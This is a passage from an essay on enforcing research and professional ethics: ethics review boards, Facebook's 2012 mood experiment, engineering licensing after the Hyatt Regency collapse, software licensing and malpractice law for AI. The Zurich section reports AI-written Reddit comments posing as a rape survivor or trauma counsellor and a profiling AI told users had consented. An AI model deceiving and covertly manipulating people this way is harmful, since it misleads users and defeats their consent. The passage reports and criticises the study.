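*The case against ethics review in the social sciences* (Schrag, 2011) collects social scientists' complaints from several countries. When Irena Grugulis wanted to watch how people learned skills at a computer games company, an ethics committee demanded written consent from about 250 employees, every delivery person, and any waitress who brought the group pizza. The committee relented after a long correspondence. The anthropologist Scott Atran wanted to interview failed suicide bombers to learn what had led them to terrorism, but a committee blocked the work, partly because it held that prisoners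 cannot consent freely. That rule makes sense for drug trials, since researchers once used prisoners as convenient test subjects, but applying it to interviews prevents prisoners from telling a researcher what they think.

Delays are worst for students, who may have only a few months for a project. Committees also disagree with one another. When a researcher sent the same proposal to the chairs of eighteen committees, their responses varied widely.

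The complaints have continued since the revision. In *Science Is the Thing*, Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025) describe how the review board at Rutgers University regularly tells Lee Jussim, a psychologist, to stop a study before it enrols more people than planned, even when the study has no federal funding. An extra participant in a survey loses a few minutes, whereas one in a drug trial is exposed to the drug. They also cite a 2006 count of at least 174 institutions that had declined to apply the federal rules to research without federal money, so Rutgers and similar universities have a choice.

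A more basic objection is that "do no harm" is sometimes the wrong principle. A doctor's duty is mainly to the patient, but a sociologist who studies powerful people may owe more to the public than to them. Huw Beynon observed a Ford factory without permission and saw managers keep the line running beside a worker's corpse. Publishing this harms the company, as it should. Rules made to protect a group can also silence people within it. Canada's 1998 policy required researchers to get approval from band councils, the governing bodies of Aboriginal communities, before interviewing members, even when those members opposed the council.

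Defenders of review point to privacy and deception. In 1979 Gerald Klerman, who ran the federal mental health agency, warned that a leak of survey records on mental illness or childhood behaviour problems could stigmatize someone for life. While studying the hidden earnings of residents in a Chicago housing project, the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh naively shared notes with two powerful residents, who used them to extort money from their neighbours. Deception is an even stronger reason for review, because people cannot walk away from a study they do not know about. Mead's argument from trust does not cover deceptive research, and even Pattullo's test would have kept it under review.

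It remains unclear how common the harm is. A 1976 survey for the national commission covered 2,039 projects and found only three with a reported breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed anyone. Harmful effects were reported in four of the 729 behavioural projects. Researchers may not hear about harm they cause, so the true numbers could be higher. Charles McCarthy, the official who drafted the 1981 rules, argued that abuses were rare because review worked. Schrag compares this to crediting a rock for keeping tigers out of an American town, where there would be none anyway.

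The 1981 exemptions offer a rough test because they loosened enforcement without changing the principles. When officials tightened the rules again in 1991, they did not cite any wave of unethical research since 1981. This supports the critics only weakly, because nobody was counting injuries and many universities had kept reviewing exempt work.

Rules that fit a field poorly also weaken the ethical norm behind them. In one survey of ethnographers, 8% thought the changes that committees recommended would protect the people they studied, while 32% thought the changes would harm them. Ethnographers are not neutral judges of their reviewers, but the system relies on their consciences once fieldwork begins. Some learn to manage the committee. The anthropologist Mary Gray, who was studying the sexual identities of minors, did not want to ask their parents for permission. Gray exaggerated the danger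 of asking, and the committee approved the study.

Still, a board with power can hold researchers to their promises. Gilbert Burnham of Johns Hopkins University told a board that a survey of deaths in Iraq would not collect names, but the survey forms had a space for them. The university suspended his right to lead research on people. Schrag counts this as a success for the system but cannot think of a similar one outside health research.

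### Facebook's experiment on its users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, worked on the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to find out whether moods spread among people who only read one another's posts. They published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

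Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Facebook then hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of their friends' negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the News Feed, the page of friends' posts, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts went on to use about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The average effects were tiny, but the effect may have been larger for a few users who were already depressed.

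The public heard several accounts of who had approved the study. According to the paper, users had agreed to Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts, "constituting informed consent for this research". *Forbes* found that the policy in force in January 2012 did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for the journal, told *The Atlantic* that the authors had reported that a local review board approved the study, apparently because Facebook alters people's feeds all the time. Cornell then said that its board had not reviewed the experiment. The board had concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results.

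In July the journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. It said that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but that its data collection might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent or letting participants opt out.

A review board might well have approved the experiment, because the Common Rule allows boards to waive consent when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. But a board would have had to ask whether the risk was minimal for everyone and whether Facebook should tell the users afterwards, and nobody outside the project had the job of asking those questions. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended such experiments, arguing that companies constantly change their products without knowing the effects, and that testing a change on some users is better than imposing it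 untested on all of them. This is a fair reply to the charge that experimenting is wrong in itself, but it does not explain why the company should be the only judge of its own tests.

Public anger had some effect, since Facebook announced in October 2014 that a panel of its own senior staff would review sensitive studies. But the company chose the reviewers and could rewrite their rules, so at least two of the six jobs were still not being done: judging breaches independently and controlling changes to the rule.

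### Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's ethics committee for social research had seen the plan. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers applied in April 2024 for a project of four studies, one of which would use AI agents in online forums. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply persuasive awards its author a symbol called a delta.

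The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. Accounts run by the researchers posted 1,783 comments written by AI, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers counted the deltas and reported that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second AI system read users' posting histories to guess their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that replies could suit them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions to this system, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

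The committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told the community's moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule against AI-generated comments. They added that they had read each comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful.

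Some research requires concealment. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, set out the usual conditions for allowing it. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the waiver of consent. Researchers must also tell participants about the concealment as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission as well, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. Hurst doubted that a study with a fake trauma therapist counted as low-risk, but admitted that a committee might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as one.

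An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had no power to enforce the standards it applied. Its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), adopt the American Psychological Association's ethics code as one of the standards that research must meet. The committee reviews a project when the project's leader applies, and it can attach conditions to a favourable opinion, but the rules set no penalty for ignoring those conditions. After an experiment it had reviewed became public, a university spokesperson called the committee's assessments "recommendations that are not legally binding" and said the researchers were responsible for their own project.

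Swiss law, by contrast, requires medical researchers in Zurich to apply to a cantonal ethics committee for research on human diseases or on the structure and function of the body. Whether the law applies depends on the study's purpose, so a project that measures only behaviour usually falls outside it. In *EthicAlly*, Grohmann (2025) describes a similar divide in Austria, where biomedical research is under strict legal oversight and social science has no such regulations.

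The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April 2025 they told their community about the experiment. By then the university had investigated and given the principal investigator a formal warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The moderators had also asked the university to block publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate to their importance.

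Reddit responded more forcefully. It banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, announced that the company was sending the university and the researchers "formal legal demands", whose content it did not disclose. Within days of the moderators' post, the university said that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish. The timing suggests that publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit influenced the researchers more than the committee's advice or the warning had. In the model of self-interested compliance, the risk to reputation was close to zero while the experiment stayed secret and rose sharply once the users knew.

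The warning may have been an even weaker penalty than it sounds because, according to Swissinfo, the university said the lead researcher had left in September, before starting the study. The data protection commissioner, who was concerned about the profiling of users, first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individual researchers. Nothing suggests the users received any compensation.

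The university announced that the committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments on their platforms. It has since issued a guide for applicants, the *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025). Researchers must explain any deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and must get written consent before using data they collected covertly. The Reddit experiment would have failed the second requirement, which may be older than the experiment. The guide does not mention online communities or platform rules, the subject of the announced reform. The committee may raise them with applicants case by case, but a researcher who read only the guide would not know to contact the moderators.

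### Missing institutions and ill-fitting ones

A principle borrowed from another field can therefore fail in two ways. The new field may lack the institution that enforced it, as happened at Facebook, so researchers can do as they like to people who have agreed to nothing. Or the field may adopt the institution without adapting it, as American social science did, so researchers follow the rules but much of what they do to comply protects nobody. The Zurich case is closer to Facebook's even though there was a committee, because the committee could turn principles into specific duties but could not make anyone perform them.

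These cases do not show how often either failure occurs. Facebook and Zurich are well known because they caused scandals, and critics of review boards collect the worst stories. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit-based papers it examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Some of the others may have had a review and not mentioned it, and many probably did not need one, because most research on Reddit only reads what people have already posted.

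The two failures call for different remedies. Zurich's committee needed the power to stop a study. American boards already had that power, and more of it would have led to more unsuitable requirements, such as consent forms for waitresses. They needed rules designed for social research, which other countries have written. Canada's social science funder helped write the national ethics policy. After severe criticism of the first edition, the second, in 2010, added a chapter on how qualitative research differs from medical experiments. Finland's national board decided that a social science project needs review only if it has one of six features, such as intervening in people's physical integrity or exposing them to exceptionally strong stimuli.

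Pattullo's 1979 test would also have sorted most of these cases sensibly. It would have exempted oral historians and Grugulis's work in the games company. The Zurich experiment would have needed review because its accounts used false identities. Facebook's experiment is harder to classify, since the company told users nothing false but withheld posts they would otherwise have seen. But even a well-designed test would have made no difference at Facebook unless somebody outside the company had the authority to apply it.

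## Why can a structural engineer lose the right to practise when a programmer cannot?

An American state can stop an engineer from designing buildings by revoking their licence, but nobody outside Facebook could have stopped its experiment. Wyoming passed the first engineering licence law in 1907, after its state engineer, Clarence Johnston, found that most maps submitted with irrigation requests were too inaccurate to use because anyone was allowed to draw them. By 1950 every state had a licensing law, according to *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023). Software developers later wrote a code of ethics that resembles the engineers' codes, but very few of them hold a licence that can be revoked.

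### What stands behind an engineer's code

The National Society of Professional Engineers, an association that campaigns for licensing, opens its code of ethics with a duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". On its own, this duty is about as vague as "do no harm". State laws give it force by controlling who may practise and by making a named person answer for each design.

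In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, published in Communications of the ACM, the software safety specialists John Knight and Nancy Leveson describe the requirements for an engineering licence as of 2001. A candidate typically needed an accredited four-year degree, a pass in an exam on engineering fundamentals, four years of acceptable experience, a pass in a second exam on engineering practice, and recommendations from licensed engineers. The exams, which are written by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, do keep people out. In the year to September 2025, 61% of first-time candidates passed the civil engineering exam for structural work, according to the council's *Squared* (2026).

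A licensed engineer has a personal seal to stamp on drawings. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals explained that state law made an engineer who sealed any plan responsible for the whole engineering project, unless the engineer attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents. Sealing plans that one had neither prepared nor personally supervised was a crime. Dozens of unlicensed people may work on a design, but the engineer who seals it cannot pass the responsibility to them.

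The state board can suspend or revoke an engineer's licence. Governors appoint most board members, so the profession does not choose who disciplines it, although about two thirds of the members are engineers or surveyors.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two of the walkways hanging above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed, killing 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year, and between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby.

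GCE had done the structural engineering. Its president, Jack Gillum, had put his seal on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan ran the project under him. In their original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway. Each walkway rested separately on the rods. Havens Steel, the company making the parts, had trouble with this arrangement and proposed two sets of rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from there to the second-floor walkway. Duncan approved the change.

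Although the two arrangements look alike, the change doubled the load on the connections between the rods and the fourth-floor walkway. If two people hang from one rope, each has to grip hard enough to hold one body. If the lower person hangs from the upper person's legs instead, the upper person's hands must hold two.

Those connections were too weak even before the change. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982) found that with the original rods they would have had about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code. After the change, they could barely support the walkways' own weight. With an estimated 63 people on the two walkways, they gave way under at most 31% of the load that a connection meeting the code should have withstood. The investigators concluded that the original design would have survived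 that evening.

Several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The city had approved the original plans. A GCE technician asked Duncan about the second set of rods, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". One of the architects asked whether the new arrangement was sound, and Duncan said it was, without having done the necessary calculations. After the lobby roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid GCE extra to check the design of the whole lobby. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel, but the engineers checked only the roof steel and reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

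The engineers blamed Havens. Duncan had expected Havens to design the connections, as steel companies often did, but Havens thought the connections on GCE's drawings were finished designs. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Hyatt Regency Skywalk Collapse Remembered*, GCE had also asked Havens to submit the rod change formally, and Havens never did.

In February 1984 Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint with a separate state commission. After 27 days of hearings, the commission found both engineers guilty of gross negligence in a 442-page decision. The board revoked their licences and the firm's certificate. The court upheld the revocations in 1988, though it threw out one finding against Gillum because the board had not included it in the charges.

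The court also rejected the argument that engineers customarily left such connections to the steel company. The law made the engineer who sealed the plans responsible, and only the legislature could change that. The engineers objected that "gross negligence" was too vague because the law did not define it. The court accepted the commission's definition, "conscious indifference to a professional duty", and thought it hard to see how such a gross failure to meet the building code could be anything else. The objection failed because an independent body could decide what the words meant and measure the design against a technical standard.

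The Missouri Court of Appeals held that the board could discipline the engineers as soon as their faulty design went into the building, whether or not anything fell down. But nobody found the breach until people had died, and the courts then took more than six years to settle the matter. Duncan and Gillum had risked losing their licences all along. In terms of Becker's model, the penalty was heavy, but there was little chance that anyone would check for a missing calculation. The case is good evidence that a state can remove an engineer who breaks the rules, but rather poor evidence that the threat of removal makes engineers careful.

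### Engineers who need no licence

The people at Havens never faced the board. Missouri had what engineers call an industrial exemption, which covered manufacturers' full-time employees if their engineering related to their employer's own products, and the court thought this included a steel company's staff.

Swenty and Swenty read the licensing laws and rules in force in January 2023 and found exemptions from licensing in every state, from three in Arkansas to 26 in Virginia. Thirty-eight states exempted manufacturing engineers, 38 exempted people in defence, space or aerospace, and 32 exempted employees of private utilities. An engineer who designs brakes for a car company therefore usually needs no licence. Industrial companies began campaigning for exemptions in 1940, when they stopped opposing the licensing laws outright.

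As a result, most American engineers do not have one. Hur, Kleiner and Wang (2018), in *The Influence of Licensing Engineers on Their Labor Market*, give these shares for three disciplines:

| Discipline | Licensed in 1995 | Licensed in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil engineering | 44% | 31% |
| Electrical engineering | 9% | 9% |
| Industrial engineering | 8% | 9% |

The figures for the two years come from different sources, so the fall among civil engineers may not be real. More recent figures cover broader groups, and they show that the licensing rate in engineering is closer to that in software than to that in medicine. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, 19.1% of people in architecture and engineering jobs held a government licence of some kind, compared with 6.4% of people in computer and mathematical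 jobs and 71.3% of healthcare practitioners.

Civil engineers are the exception largely because their designs often go to a government agency for approval. Knight and Leveson explain that states usually require a licence from engineers who sell their services directly to the public, and for roads, buildings and other projects whose plans need this approval. The official who receives the plans can check for a licensed engineer's seal. Designs for washing machines and payroll programs don't go to the city for approval, so no official makes this check.

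Defenders of the exemption argue that a manufacturer already has to pay for the harm its products do, so licensing its staff would add little. ASME (2014), the mechanical engineers' society, complained that each state set its own rules for keeping a licence up to date, and offered to reconsider its support for the exemption if most boards adopted similar ones. NSPE (2014) wanted states to phase out the exemption wherever an engineer in charge of work could endanger the public. Massachusetts ended the exemption for engineers working for gas companies, but only after gas explosions around Lawrence in 2018 killed one person and injured 21.

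### When enforcing a code was illegal

Licensing gives legal force to the rules a state adopts, but a professional society's code can also contain rules the state has not adopted. In July 1964 NSPE adopted a rule against competitive bidding. An engineer could not tell a client the price of a job until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

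The federal government sued in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. NSPE replied that the rule protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would spend less time on their designs and clients would hire the cheapest engineer regardless of ability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. It reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and a private society could not exempt its members just because it thought competition was harmful. The Court called NSPE's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

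After the ruling, NSPE could no longer tell engineers that competitive bidding was unethical. But the Court said that ethical norms could serve to regulate and promote competition, and that NSPE could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

Congress, unlike NSPE, was free to limit price competition. The Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to choose engineers and architects for their competence and qualifications, at a fair and reasonable price (ASCE, 2007). Many states have similar laws. The idea that clients should not simply hire the cheapest engineer survived for much public work because legislators had adopted it too. Without such legislation, competitors who agree among themselves to keep a costly norm may be breaking the law.

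### How software got a code but no licence

In 1993 two computing societies began working together to make software engineering a profession. They were the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members include researchers and working programmers, and the Computer Society of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute. The societies set out to define what software engineers should know, how they should behave, and what universities should teach.

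The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society approved a joint code of ethics for software engineers in 1998. Its preamble refers to "the health, safety and welfare of the public", almost the same phrase as in NSPE's code. One clause asks software engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. Gillum had a similar duty when he sealed the Hyatt drawings, but the law also made him personally responsible for them.

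ACM can discipline its members, and its general code of ethics at the time said that it might expel them for gross misconduct. Expulsion could embarrass a prominent researcher, who might value ACM's conferences and journals. It means much less to a programmer at a bank or a games company, because no law requires programmers to join ACM and employers seldom ask whether they have. Most programmers have never joined, so ACM cannot expel them.

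Expulsion from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) would not take away an engineer's licence. The Supreme Court noted in 1978 that NSPE had 69,000 members, while about 325,000 engineers were registered with the states. Most registered engineers therefore did not belong to the society, but all of them answered to a state board. Software had no such board, and developers may also have paid little attention to their code of ethics. Andrew McNamara and colleagues reported in 2018 that reading the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics made no observable difference to developers' decisions.

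In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers, and its licensing board asked the two societies to help define what an exam should test. The request divided them. ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature and ineffective, and ACM stopped helping with the exam. It stayed on the joint committee for another year, hoping to continue the work on what software engineers should know, but left in June 2000. John White and Barbara Simons, who set out ACM's position in Communications of the ACM, report that the council had come to think the committee was mainly serving the Texas request.

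The IEEE Computer Society kept working on licensing with NSPE and the Texas board. Texas had at first licensed some software engineers on experience alone, but it closed that route in 2006, and candidates then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering. A dedicated software exam opened in 2013. According to NCEES, 81 candidates took the exam in its first five annual sittings. NCEES decided in February 2018 to drop it, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

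NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the software exam had 15 first-time takers in April 2017, compared with 37 for agricultural and biological engineering and 317 for chemical engineering. Tim Miller, who ran the exams, said that few people with software degrees took the earlier exam on fundamentals, and that if the boards "aren't regulating" the profession, "it's tough to get people to take the exam". Passing gave software engineers a title but hardly any work that unlicensed colleagues could not already do.

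### Should programmers need a licence?

Opponents of licensing objected mainly that the exams tested the wrong things and that licences would not make software safer. Every candidate had to pass the exam on fundamentals, which included fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. White and Simons thought that studying these would take time away from more relevant subjects. Knight and Leveson, who chaired a task force on safety-critical software for ACM, added that the exams had become entirely multiple-choice after legal challenges to subjective grading. They doubted that such questions could show whether somebody could build the software for a medical implant, for example. A typical exam also took three years to update, by which time parts of it would be out of date.

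David Parnas, a computer scientist who helped to found the study of software design, disagreed, arguing that software engineers need much of the science and mathematics that other engineers learn because their programs often control physical machines. That argument applies well to people who write software for aircraft or power stations, but only weakly to people who write accounting programs. Donald Bagert, the first person Texas licensed as a software engineer, thought that software engineers should lead in shaping the licensing system. Some members of an ACM advisory panel agreed. They expected states to license software engineers with or without ACM's help, and some of them hoped that designing a licence would make the field mature faster.

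The panel's majority thought taking part would mislead the public. According to *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, the Texas board wanted licences "to assure the public safety", but the panel thought nobody knew how to write a test that would do so. Software had no equivalent of building codes. White and Simons similarly feared people would treat a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software.

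The comparison with building codes is strong because the investigators in Kansas City could say exactly how far the walkways fell short of the code. But an engineering licence does not guarantee a safe design, as the Hyatt walkways show, and the board's case did not rest only on the code. Duncan told an architect that a design was sound without having done the calculations, and the engineers reported a check they had not made. A board could recognize the same behaviour in a programmer who falsely reported running a safety test, even if experts disagreed about how to write good software.

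The opponents also asked who would need the licence. Designers, coders, testers and managers all shape a large program, and Knight and Leveson doubted that licensing all of them would be practical or useful. The construction industry's practice partly answers this objection, since only the engineer who seals the plans needs a licence. But a building's plans are mostly settled before construction starts, while a company may change its software every week, so somebody would have to decide which changes needed a new seal.

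The objection to licensing that has held up best concerns the industrial exemption. Knight and Leveson pointed out that nearly everyone who writes safety-critical software works for a company or a government, and so would not need a licence. The Texas scheme applied to consultants but not to employees of the companies that made the dangerous systems. Texas still had 23 exemptions in 2023, more than all but two other states. Supporters could reply that states should narrow the exemption, as Massachusetts later did for gas engineers. But nobody narrowed it for software, so few of the people writing safety-critical software would have had to take the licensing exam, however good it was.

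Each side also suspected the other's position of being self-serving. The ACM council's account suggests that groups funded by licensing fees saw programmers as a "good growth area". But licensing would have exposed ACM's members to malpractice suits, a drawback Knight and Leveson listed. Economists worry that licensing lets a profession keep out competitors and raise its pay. Hur and colleagues tested this for civil, electrical and industrial engineers and found only small effects, perhaps because employers can hire unlicensed engineers for much of the work. They did not measure whether licensed engineers' designs were safer, although safety was the stated subject of the dispute.

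Almost nobody took the software exam, even though it finally let candidates be tested on professional practice in their own subject. This suggests that the lack of a suitable exam was not the only obstacle to licensing. But the low turnout shows only that few software engineers wanted a voluntary licence, and is little evidence of how a compulsory one would have affected their software.

Knight and Leveson wanted software to be regulated through a mixture of measures, which might include government oversight, independent inspection of the software itself, and better education, with each industry choosing what suited it. Inspecting the software has an advantage over licensing programmers because it applies no matter who wrote the code or whether that person was an employee.

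### Where software licensing stands now

NCEES no longer offers a national software exam for American state boards to use. The closest is its computer engineering exam, which had 21 first-time takers in the year to September 2025, compared with 2,632 for electrical power. Across all engineering, NCEES counted a record of more than a million state licences in 2025, although engineers licensed in several states are counted more than once. But it is busy defending the existing system. That year it tracked 245 bills affecting licensing boards in 48 states and complained of attempts to weaken the standards.

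In Canada the dispute has been mainly about the title "engineer", which the provinces restrict to people licensed by their professional regulators. In the late 1990s Newfoundland's regulator and a national engineering council sued Memorial University for offering a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. The parties later paused the lawsuit and turned to mediation.

Alberta's engineering regulator asked a court to stop Jobber, a software company, from giving unlicensed employees titles such as "software engineer". The judge refused in November 2023, and the province soon changed its law to let people use that title without a licence. Ontario's regulator still objects to unlicensed people using it, but an employer there can usually satisfy the regulator by changing the employee's title to "software developer", without changing the work.

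## Can lawsuits give software and AI codes the force they lack?

Most programmers have no licence that a board could revoke, but people injured by their software can still sue. In medicine, lawsuits back up the licensing board, because courts judge doctors by the norms of their own profession and make those who fall short pay damages. If courts judged software and AI developers the same way, the developers' codes of ethics could gain legal force without a new regulator. American courts have almost always refused to do this, but injured people have other ways to sue, and some of those are getting easier.

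### How a profession's norms become law

In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. *Malpractice* is negligence in professional work, where the jury compares the defendant with other members of the profession. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that jurors may ask only whether a doctor departed from the profession's customary practice, not whether the custom was sensible. They usually need expert witnesses to explain the custom. A doctor can even rely on a minority school of thought that most colleagues reject.

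*Product liability* depends on whether the product sold was defective. *Strict liability* for a dangerous activity makes whoever carries it on pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Suppose a developer skips a safety test, and its chatbot's advice about mixing medicines puts a user in intensive care. A product liability claim would depend on whether the chatbot was defective. If running the chatbot counted as a dangerous activity, the developer would be liable for the harm even if it had done the test.

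| Legal theory | What the court would ask about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Would a reasonable person have run the test? |
| Malpractice | Do competent developers customarily run such a test? |
| Product liability | Was the chatbot defective, for example because a safer design was feasible? |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | Did the chatbot's advice cause the injury? |

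A malpractice suit is the most direct way for a court to enforce a profession's own norms. But the court enforces what the profession's members customarily do, which may differ from what their code requires. If a code requires a safety test that nearly everyone skips, a developer who skips it has followed custom. Malpractice law would therefore do little to enforce a code that a whole field had adopted but did not follow.

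### Why courts refused to treat developers as professionals

In *Computer Malpractice*, the lawyer Kaner reviewed the American cases in the mid-1990s and counted between one and five successful malpractice suits over computer services, depending on the definition. In the leading case rejecting such a claim, decided in 1979, a National Cash Register salesman had studied Chatlos Systems' business and advised the company to buy a computer system, which never performed several of the promised functions. A federal court in New Jersey held the seller liable for breach of contract but refused to create a new kind of malpractice claim, reasoning that an activity does not deserve greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business.

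In 1992, another New Jersey federal court explained this more fully in a dispute between a computer company and a hospital. The court said that clients trust professionals more than they trust ordinary sellers because professional standards and state licensing hold professionals to a higher level of care. It concluded that "such a trust is unwarranted" where no such code of ethics binds a person.

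Under this reasoning, courts gave software codes no legal force because they did not regard developers as professionals, a status they withheld partly because no code bound developers. The joint code that the two computing societies approved in 1998 was unlikely to change this, since ACM could at most expel a member who ignored it.

An Indiana court had taken a different view in 1986. A programming firm had told an oil company that it could design a system to meet the company's needs, though the firm knew it lacked the skill. The court held that anyone who claims a skill, whether a programmer, lawyer or building contractor, must show the diligence of well-informed members of their trade. Kaner thought this was the only American case that clearly recognised computer malpractice.

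### An accounting firm and its own guidelines

The other notable exception is *Diversified Graphics, Ltd. v. Groves* (1989), decided by the 8th Circuit, a federal appeals court. Diversified Graphics, a screen printer with no computer expertise, hired the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney to help it obtain a "turnkey" system, one its existing staff could run without much training. The system was hard to operate and did not meet the company's needs. A jury awarded $150,000 for negligence but put 45% of the blame on Diversified Graphics, which left the accountants to pay $82,500.

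Ernst & Whinney argued on appeal that the other side's expert had never properly stated the professional standard. The court agreed that much of the testimony was only personal opinion. But the evidence also included the firm's own *Guidelines to Practice*, which incorporated the accountants' national standards for consulting work. These required a consultant to plan and supervise the work adequately, gather enough data, and tell the client about any reservations. The court held that the guidelines and the experts' testimony were together enough for a jury to find that the firm had fallen short.

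A lawsuit can give a written code force without a regulator. If a firm writes down how it will work, a client who has suffered a loss can produce the document in court, and the jury can compare it with what the firm did. A plaintiff might use an AI company's published testing policy in the same way.

This precedent is unlikely to help much, though, because the standards belonged to accountants, an already recognised profession, and happened to cover advice about computers. In 1992 a New York court rejected a malpractice claim against the same firm, by then called Ernst & Young, over similar consulting work, holding that the firm's role as the client's accountant made no difference. The precedent may also encourage companies to write vaguer guidelines, since detailed ones could be used against them.

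### Lost money and signed disclaimers

Developers can still face ordinary negligence and product liability claims. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025), a note in the New York University Law Review, describes claims that courts have allowed over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection because of its computer chip. These cases involved physical danger, but developers face almost no liability when faulty software only costs people money.

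One reason is the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents people from suing in negligence over purely financial losses. Between strangers, the rule protects a company from unlimited claims after a moment's carelessness. When a buyer sues a seller, courts reason that their contract should have settled who would bear such losses. The rule varies from state to state, but it matters a great deal for software because most programs do not control anything physical, and they can shut down a business or delete its records without hurting anyone. In 2024 a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused losses of about $10 billion.

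The second reason is that software companies disclaim liability in their contracts. Courts routinely enforce these disclaimers, even though customers usually have to accept the contract as written. Kaner describes a repairman from Wang Laboratories who corrupted a clinic's last backup disk and destroyed five years of medical and accounting records. The contract limited the damages, and the clinic could escape the limit only by proving gross negligence, which the court found it had not done. In Becker's model, the customer had agreed to a smaller penalty before anyone broke the norm.

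Malpractice law largely removes both obstacles. A client can recover financial losses from a careless professional, and courts do not let professionals contract out of their duty of care. When courts decided that developers were not professionals, they therefore denied customers this remedy.

### Should the law defer to AI developers?

Choi thinks the courts misunderstood what makes a profession. In his theory, professional status is a form of deference suited to work that meets three conditions: practitioners have to rely on judgment because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are common even when the work is competent, and society cannot do without the service. When a doctor loses a patient or a lawyer loses a case, a jury looking back can too easily find fault. The law therefore lets the profession set its own minimum standard, and courts hold practitioners liable only when they fall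 below it.

On this view, a licence or a code of ethics is neither necessary nor sufficient for malpractice law to apply. Courts first applied it to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its practitioners were fighting among themselves. Choi argues that software development meets the three conditions, because experts disagree about how to do it well and no amount of testing can rule out a serious error in a large program.

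Choi is less sure about AI. People choose the learning method, some settings and the training data, but training then runs automatically, so a court has fewer human decisions to examine. Developers can also measure how well a model performs on data not used in training, though models often do worse in use than in these tests. But he expects that experts may come to agree on basic standards for at least some of this work, and a jury could then apply the ordinary test of reasonable care.

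In 2024 Choi also doubted that AI was an essential service. He compared it to flying in the early twentieth century, when American law treated aviation as an exceptionally dangerous activity and imposed strict liability for crashes. The law relaxed as flying became safer and more common. Choi recommends the same sequence for AI, starting with strict liability.

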